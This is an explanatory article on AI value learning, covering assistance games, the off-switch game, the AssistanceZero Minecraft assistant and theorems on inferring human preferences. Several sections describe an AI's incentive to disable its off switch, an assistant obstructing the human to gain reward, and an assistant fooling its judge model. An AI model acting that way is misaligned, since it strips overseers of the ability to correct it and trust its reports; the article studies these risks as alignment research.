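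The machine's actions can also change the operator. If it rates outcomes by its estimate of the operator's preferences, it may favor actions that make the operator easier to please. Forbidding the machine to influence the operator wouldn't work, because every question it asks to clear up an ambiguity influences the operator a little. Hibbard's proposal to consult people as they were before the system acted removes the incentive to change them, but it also means the machine would learn nothing from what they say afterwards.

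## The case for machines that stay uncertain and learn with the user

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person, infers a reward function and then acts on it. The person has no reason to help the machine learn, and the machine does nothing to find out more. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, think a machine should instead learn its goal while working with the person, and should stay uncertain about that goal as it acts. The machine then treats everything the person does, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about the goal.

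### Russell's three principles

Russell set out this view for general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as three principles for people who build AI:

1. The machine has only one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about their preferences.

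These principles are guidelines for designers, not laws that the machine has to look up. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. A machine built on the principles has no purposes of its own and values its own survival only as a means of being useful.

Most of the benefit comes from the uncertainty, because a machine that is unsure of its goal can take a person's objection as a sign that it has the goal wrong.

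*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper that Russell co-wrote, presents the same ideas as a game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function. Only the person knows the function at the start, and the assistant learns about it by interacting with the person. The paper credits *Human Compatible* with the argument that such games "could form the core of a solution" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

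### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formally defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and named it CIRL, short for the paper's title. Researchers now mostly call it an assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no incentive to teach.

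Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from two flaws in the plan of having a robot learn a person's reward function by observation and then act on it. One is that the robot might adopt the reward function as its own, so that after watching someone who wants coffee in the morning, it would want coffee too. Giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising reward for the human easily fixes this, much as in Bostrom's example of the sealed envelope.

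The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to do it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it try, even if the coffee was undrinkable at first.

Their game has the following parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

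Here *S* is the set of world states, and A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible goals, and the function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions if the goal is θ. P₀ is the prior probability distribution over starting states and goals, and γ is the discount factor.

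A random draw from P₀ fixes the starting state and the goal θ. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know P₀. At every step both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then earn the same reward, but the robot never observes it. The robot therefore has no reward signal to take over, a risk that the 2015 research priorities raised about reinforcement learning. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both do so when it raises the shared total.

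Games in which two players hold different private information are usually extremely hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because only the human's goal, θ, is private. It can be treated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes, and if you want a sandwich, take bread". The human applies the rule to the true goal, and the coordinator learns something about the goal from the human's action. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Each state is a pair of a world state and a goal, so there are only |S| × |Θ| states. The POMDP form also means that the robot can play optimally without remembering the whole history, as long as it knows the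 current world state and keeps an up-to-date probability for each goal.

With three possible human actions and six goals, the coordinator still has 3⁶, or 729, rules to choose from at every step, and three possible robot actions bring the number of combinations to 2,187. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid comparing them all in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. During planning, the algorithm already has the robot's response to each human action. Because the human knows the goal, the algorithm can work out what the human would do under each goal and ignore every other rule. It then compares only the robot's three actions.

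Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking task in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With three recipes and two ingredients, the old method took 394 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six in about 0.3 seconds. The new method also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. It accepts any human model in which the chance of an action depends on the action's value, including Boltzmann rationality. Malik and colleagues say they are far from handling the real world.

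### Why an expert working alone teaches badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that demonstrating a task perfectly can be the wrong way to teach it. A person needs paperclips, each worth θ to them, and staples, each worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

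Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below a half, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make themselves but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

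In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An expert working alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The benefit here is modest: averaged over every possible θ, teaching adds about 0.27 to a total of 69. But the example proves that a person who knows the robot is learning has a reason to break the assumption that the robot learns by.

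The 2016 experiment tested the same idea in a simulated grid-navigation task. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the available time. The robot inferred a reward function from the route, using Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy version of IRL, and then had to collect as much reward as it could from a random starting point. The researchers tested two simulated humans on the same 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. One took the route with the highest reward. The other balanced the route's reward against how well the route would represent the whole reward function to a robot using IRL.

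The teaching routes did better on all three measures. The main one was regret, the gap between what the robot collected and what it would have collected if it had known the true rewards. In the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teacher visits both areas of high reward.

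Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the human had an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's route, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't tell apart the many reward functions that would produce the same route.

The human teacher was simulated and knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running. In practice, a person and a robot would have to arrive at compatible strategies without agreeing on them first, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work. The cooking task shows why compatible strategies matter. The robot begins by preparing meat, which both the soup and the sandwich need. A human who ignores the robot might add bread next, but both recipes also use bread, so the robot learns little. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a human who wants a sandwich does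 nothing for a turn. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human wants a sandwich, provided it expects such signals.

Malik and colleagues found that the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. When the simulated human signalled in this way, the pair succeeded over 90% of the time, even if the human sometimes made mistakes. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70% for a perfectly rational human and 40% for one who made mistakes. In a pilot with real people, which they call very preliminary, they also found some evidence that people teach robots by signalling.

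### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell put it in 2016, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. Soares and others had earlier tried adjusting the robot's utility function, which at best made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

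In the new game the robot is considering an action, such as throwing out a pile of papers it found on the floor. Let U be the value of that action to the human, compared with 0 for switching the robot off. The human knows U but can't simply tell the robot. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

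A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore brings U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know U, so it averages over its beliefs:

$$\text{wait} = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)], \qquad \text{act} = \mathbb{E}[U], \qquad \text{switch off} = 0$$

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same holds for the averages, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

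Suppose the papers are probably rubbish, so U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the machine whenever the papers matter.

The same reasoning led the robot vacuum cleaner to watch its owner before choosing a plan, since free information never has negative value. The reasoning holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning might hit the switch, waiting would give some mixture of U and 0, and the robot could always do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

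People aren't perfectly rational, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas that work for any pattern of mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p* whatever the value of U, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10, or 6 − 10*p*. This is more than 2, the value of acting without waiting, only while *p* is below 0.4.

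The kind of mistake the person makes also matters. Waiting is worth 4 if they never block a good plan but let through half of the bad ones, and 3 if they stop every bad plan but also half of the good ones.

The threshold of 0.4 comes from a simple rule. If a plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks it is good with probability *q* of at least a half, waiting beats acting exactly when *p* is less than 1 − *q*. The robot therefore defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. But a robot that is 99% sure of its plan defers only to a human who makes mistakes less than one time in a hundred. Russell's second principle requires only that the machine start out uncertain, while this argument for safety works only if the uncertainty lasts for as long as the human might have to step in. The robot's confidence must also be justified, since a robot with a wrong prior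 can be 99% sure and still mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of mistakes, in which the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). The human is less reliable when β is larger and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 10, the human misjudges the papers 27% of the time, so waiting is worth 3.3 and the robot asks. If the papers were worth only +1 or −1, the same human would be wrong 47.5% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 0.13 and acting 0.2, so the robot would act without asking. A robot built this way would ask about important things and handle trivial ones on its own, which is roughly what most people would want from a helper.

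When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human's corrections were random. It equals the size of the robot's best guess times the probability of C, the event that the human overrides that guess. The other term is the robot's uncertainty times how strongly the human's choice responds to U on average. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain or when the human is more responsive.

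A robot shouldn't always defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot gave the human the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for the human's decision but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, so the result doesn't cover a robot that can learn elsewhere. Such a robot might disable the switch, consult the other source and then decide for itself.

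### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, most studies of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer and simple two-dimensional grids. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals closer in variety to those of real users, so they built a task in the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant must help a human build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each player can choose from over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Both players gain a point whenever either one places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake. The assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing almost nothing about the goal, but it needs to know a lot to help decorate the finished house.

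The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated human who completed about 71% of a house alone. Nearly all of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, it built 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building. This slight change to the shared reward could therefore create the kind of conflict that the game was designed to remove.

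Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through sequences of moves. That search relies on knowing the reward for each move and what happens next, but in an assistance game the reward depends on a hidden goal and what happens next depends on the human. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search scores each move by its average reward over the predicted houses. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158.

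The assistant's quality depends on the simulated human used to train it, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine in which the person built alone and nine with an experienced player helping. They measured each model's error in predicting people's actions and how fast the model built alone.

| Human model | How it works | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
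|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Seeks reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | Seeks reward by searching | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | Copies recorded actions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Best combined model | Copies, then searches for reward | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality, the human model behind much of IRL, and it predicted real behaviour worst. The imitation models made small errors that accumulated, so they built too slowly. The combined models predicted people nearly as well as the imitation models and built at about the right speed. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, so the researchers used one of these models for the rest of their tests.

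They then compared the AssistanceZero assistant with one trained by imitation, a method that resembles the early stages of training a chatbot. The imitation assistant learned first from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from the recordings of the experienced helper. It built about 3% of the house and saved the simulated human four actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved 66 actions.

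Sixteen people also took part in a user study. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a skilled human helper who couldn't see the plan. They didn't know which helper was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7 on average, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

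The comparison with imitation is a little lopsided. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitation assistant, but it had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. More importantly, they didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method they hope assistance games will replace. In RLHF, developers use human judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores an AI system's outputs, and then train the system to get high scores. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that it would be hard to judge single actions in Minecraft, where more than half of what an assistant does is walk around. This is a fair reason, but the claim that assistance games would improve on RLHF remains untested.

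One plan for testing this approach uses language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and the possible goals would come from a large collection of written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have to work out the task over several messages, which would give it a reason to ask clarifying questions. RLHF gives it little reason to do so. The assistant would also gain less by fooling the simulated human, because the judge would score it against the task description. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the human never sees, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the human had missed.

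The plan is plausible, but its protection against deception depends on how reliable the judge is, because an assistant that learned to fool the judging model would still score well. Tests for code are harder to cheat, but somebody has to write them and may leave out something the user cares about.

### When one action settles the goal

Solving an assistance game exactly is still too slow for most practical uses. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a class of games that a simple procedure can solve exactly. They also show how badly a robot using IRL can fail in a very small game.

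A human and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape but the robot gives it a prior of only 0.2. A robot using IRL assumes that the human is working alone, so it expects someone building the first shape to always start at the side and someone building the L to do so half the time. If the human starts at the side, the probability of the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still thinks the L more likely and puts its block on top. If the human starts on top, the robot adds its block at the side. The robot therefore completes an L whatever the human does, and this happens whenever its prior for the first shape is below one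 third. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one.

Their alternative is a robot that expects the human to choose moves with the robot's inferences in mind. It infers that someone who wanted the L would start on top, since that would leave no doubt even for a robot using IRL, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain after one move, starting from any prior that gave each shape some chance.

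Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signalling actions and the human loses nothing by using them. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions, in time that grows in proportion to the number of goals and actions. Every goal needs at least one action that signals no other goal, so there must be at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft task doesn't meet this requirement, since it has over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and about 20,000 actions. They leave games in which several goals share a signal for later work, since these would take more than one step to resolve. They tested the method only on the block example, without human participants.

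### What the designer still supplies

Nobody in these games writes down what the user wants, but the designer still has to supply four things before the robot can start learning.

| | Off-switch game | Minecraft assistant | One-round block game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of goals | Every value that U might have | Houses made from nine kinds of block and empty space | Two shapes |
| The shared prior | The robot's starting beliefs about U | A collection of houses that people had built for an earlier study | Any prior that gives both shapes some chance |
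| The human model | Rational, or wrong at a known rate | Imitation plus search, from 18 sessions with five people | Nearly perfect reasoning by someone who expects the robot to read signals |
| The rules of the game | One decision and a switch that works | One point per correct block, with a goal that never changes | Alternate turns, with a point gained or lost per block |

The designer can't always supply an accurate prior over what users want. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a company that builds robots for customers it has never met and gets its prior from market research, so the prior is only as accurate as that research. The Minecraft assistant got its prior from houses, so a person who wanted to build a bridge would probably have to keep removing walls the assistant had added.

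## The objection that learned goals still need hand-made assumptions

A value learner observes what people do, and it can infer what they want only through a human model, the assumption that links a person's goals to their behaviour. Critics point out that somebody has to write that assumption, and that watching people can't show whether it is right. If it is wrong, the machine will learn the wrong goal even from good evidence. The designer no longer has to write down the goal, but has to write down how people fall short of what they want, which is also difficult. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in common use.

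### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this objection into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner is their version of the human model and covers all of the person's habits, biases and lapses. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out the reward function from it.

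Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Even so, they prove that for any reward function and any policy π, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Ng and Russell avoided this problem by assuming that the person is perfectly rational, which fixed the planner in advance.

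Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner sweeps up the breakfast crumbs every morning except Sunday, when the owner rushes off to play football. Most people would say the owner wants a clean floor but forgets about it when in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour, and they call these pairs degenerate.

| Reading | What the owner wants | How the owner acts | What a robot serving that goal would do |
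|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A clean floor every day | Well, except when rushed | Sweep on Sunday |
| Perfectly rational | Sweeping from Monday to Saturday, crumbs on Sunday | Always does what they want most | Leave the crumbs on Sunday |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Crumbs from Monday to Saturday, sweeping on Sunday | Always does what they want least | Stop the weekday sweeping and sweep on Sunday |
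| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the same routine whatever they want | Anything |

In the rational reading, the person earns one point for whatever they do in each situation and nothing for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the most points. In the anti-rational reading, the person loses a point for what they do instead of earning one, and the planner takes the action with the fewest points. The indifferent reading scores every action at zero, like the "silly" solutions to Ng and Russell's condition, and its planner's choices don't depend on the scores.

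All four readings predict the same behaviour on every day of the week. If the observer knew that the owner was perfectly rational, watching the owner in enough different environments would reveal nearly everything about the rewards except their scale. Without that knowledge, more watching can't show which reading is right, because each one already matches what the owner would do in any environment.

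Hedging between possible reward functions offers limited protection. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever a robot does, some reward function leaves it with at least half the worst possible regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best available result. Suppose a clean floor is worth either +1 or −1 to the owner, and a dirty floor is worth the opposite. A robot that always cleans risks a regret of 2. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean averages 0 in either case, so its regret is 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

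Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Results like this are common in machine learning and usually do little harm. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data, and learning algorithms choose among them by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Here, however, that preference probably favours the degenerate readings, even though they look contrived.

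Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something, its *Kolmogorov complexity*. If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But each degenerate pair adds only a few lines to that program, such as an instruction to ignore the reward function and follow the policy.

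Suppose the policy takes a million bits and each of these conversions takes at most 100. Every pair that fits then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100. The sensible reading can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, and there is good reason to think it is much longer, because it has to record how strong each of the owner's biases is. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading needs such figures for one particular person. If they took up 10,000 bits, a learner that halves a reading's probability for each extra bit would practically rule out the sensible one.

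Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture, and their support for it is qualitative. People in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible reading of someone's behaviour therefore depends partly on information about the person judging it, which the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that if there were a short procedure for inferring goals from behaviour, thousands of years of thought about rationality would probably have found it. This is fairly persuasive but some way from a proof.

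The most worrying case arises even without the conjecture. Replacing the reward function in the sensible reading with its exact opposite, and reversing the planner to match, leaves the behaviour unchanged. This takes only a few extra instructions, so the reading in which a person wants a clean floor and the one in which they want a dirty floor are about equally simple. One might still be simpler by a few bits, but nothing guarantees that it would be the right one.

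The proofs do depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading is the single character 0 and every other reading is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write, and they admit that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. This gap doesn't help the designer much, because building a language around the right reading requires already knowing which reading is right.

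They also checked other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate readings. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help much either, because a learner could use the indifferent reading in half of all situations and the rational reading in the other half.

### Predicting people isn't enough

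Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, approached the same difficulty more practically in his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thinks this problem is wide open.

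A machine can use the table only to imitate the owner, even though the table is perfectly accurate and machine learning normally counts a more accurate model as a better one. The machine would leave the crumbs on Sunday too. To be more useful than a copy of the owner, it has to know that Sunday is a lapse, but the table records only what the owner does. Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" in IRL because it determines which parts of the person's behaviour the machine should keep and which it should throw out.

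He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He doesn't count on cognitive science for an answer either. Because evolution produced the brain, the most principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is no use to someone who wants help running a household.

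An accurate model of human error matters less when a machine only has to match an expert, since it can copy one. Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave more or less rationally. He doesn't think they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company. In those tasks the machine is supposed to do better than the available experts, so its makers need to know where the experts go wrong.

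### How a wrong model misreads ordinary people

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, machine learning researchers who consider IRL promising overall, describe everyday cases in which a misspecified model goes wrong. The model can be wrong about what a person can do, knows, or is planning.

Suppose someone walks to a café and finds it closed. A model that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the model may conclude that they like resetting it. If a pilot hits back by reflex when a passenger attacks, the software that labels the actions has to build in a contentious view about whether reflexes are evidence of a person's values.

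Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last one. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans applied IRL to this behaviour, using a model in which people act optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the model gave a very high probability that Alice didn't care enough about the task to justify the effort. When she did it, the estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the model treated the whole sequence as noise.

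Steinhardt and Evans also ran a model that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give immediate effort and rewards far too much weight. Suppose the finished paper is worth 3 to Alice, the effort counts as 1 against that, the reward comes the day after the deadline, and anything *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. Effort today feels like 1 and effort tomorrow like 0.5, so she puts it off. On the last day she can't put it off, and the reward now feels like 1.5, so she does the work. This model never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper, but only because they had included hyperbolic discounting among its possibilities.

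Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal and a few small mistakes elsewhere could easily do worse, so a learner that selects for accurate prediction may choose the model with the wrong goal. One could object that finer details, such as how the person studies, would expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans agree that this is reasonable, but point to language modelling, where models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than models that included it. The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't evidence about human goals.

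Unlimited data wouldn't remove the problem. A long-term smoker might keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking would then correctly predict his behaviour in many imagined situations. Most people still wouldn't want a helpful machine to keep offering him cigarettes, but their reason would be what they know about addiction, not a more accurate prediction of his behaviour.

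Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then optimise for those irrationalities. They add that separating the two correctly is also risky, because a system that knows people's irrationalities can exploit them.

### Weaker assumptions about people

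Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. They must therefore share some beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and these beliefs can't all come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*. If a small set of them were enough, a designer could write those down and the machine could learn the rest from data.

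Rohin Shah, who edited a series of posts on value learning in 2018 and 2019, describes his research in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* as a search for weaker assumptions that still allow some reasonable form of IRL. His *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists several candidates, including the assumption that regret is bad. That assumption would count heavily against the anti-rational reading of the vacuum cleaner's owner, in which the owner does the worst possible thing every day. It would not count against the rational and indifferent readings, in which the owner has no regret, and it would count slightly against the sensible reading, in which every Sunday is a mistake.

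A more promising assumption is that what people say and what they do should mostly point to the same goals. An owner who comes home on Sunday and says "I meant to sweep this morning" gives evidence against all three degenerate readings. Shah knew of no work on resolving conflicts between speech and action but was optimistic about it.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues use a more realistic model of human planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They model a person as someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Because the model allows for mistakes caused by lack of foresight, an observer can infer a person's goal even from a plan that fails.

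Looking inside the person might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, who can lose only if her opponent holds one particular pair of cards. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may have called because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she trusts his confidence and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same either way, but the calculation behind it is different, so someone who could read the calculation could tell which she wanted. For a human player, that would require another assumption, about what the relevant parts of her brain represent.

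Weaker assumptions also tend to support weaker conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can generally infer the learner's preferred action in each situation but nothing else. It can't rank the other actions, which a robot would need to do if the preferred one were unavailable. Under stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality, the paper gives a limit on how far off the inferred rewards can be. But nobody is perfectly Boltzmann-rational, because that would require knowing the exact value of every action.

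Shah accepts that every assumption about mistakes risks misspecification, but he hopes that a model that is "not too misspecified" will still lead to a good outcome. He says that keeping the machine uncertain doesn't replace the assumption, because a machine that averages over many goals still maximises a single function, as Dewey's value learner does.

### Cases where somebody knows the goal

The theorem applies to an observer that sees only behaviour. If the observer also has examples of behaviour where the goal is already known, it can learn how behaviour relates to goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answer.

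For each of many tasks, the method uses recordings of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network compresses the recordings into a short numerical code for the task. A second network uses that code to predict the reward of a new state. Training adjusts both networks until the predicted rewards match the labels.

The method doesn't need a hand-written planner, and the behaviour it learns from doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. An owner who points at the crumbs isn't cleaning the floor, but the gesture is good evidence of what the owner wants, and the networks can learn to use it. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best guesses that the behaviour allows.

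In principle, the method also solves the Sunday puzzle. Researchers could record hundreds of people who had agreed to keep a floor clean, and the networks would learn that such people skip a day when they are in a hurry.

Schwarzer and colleagues require the behaviour in use to come from the same source as the behaviour in training, which is a strong condition. The new owner has to lapse in the same ways as the people in the recordings, and someone with a bad back or different ideas about how to spend Sunday may not. The need for labels also limits the method. Researchers can tell someone to reach for a particular object and be sure of the goal, but they can't assign anyone a view of how to live and then check the label. Labelled cases are therefore easiest to get for small tasks, where a person's goal was already clearest.

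### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Perhaps it is enough for an AI to learn what people want in small tasks. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by Christiano, distinguishes this from learning a person's long-term goals. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants over the very long term, so that it could keep pursuing their goals after their death. If humanity disappeared, it could even rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner works out that the person wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without adding new ones. It corrects only errors that the person would recognise as errors.

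Shah defines the terms slightly differently. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, ambitious value learning aims at a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable machine could safely maximise it. In *What is narrow value learning?*, narrow value learning aims at behaviour that people want in a limited domain. He treats the difference as a matter of degree, from learning which food someone likes to learning their life goals, and notes that most work on IRL is narrow.

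A narrow learner needs much weaker assumptions about how people make mistakes. In a small domain people act nearly rationally, and someone who asks for an appointment will notice if it is on the wrong day. The narrow approach can also go beyond imitation. Shah points out that a supervisor can often judge behaviour she couldn't produce herself, so a system that learns from her judgements can become better at the task than she is.

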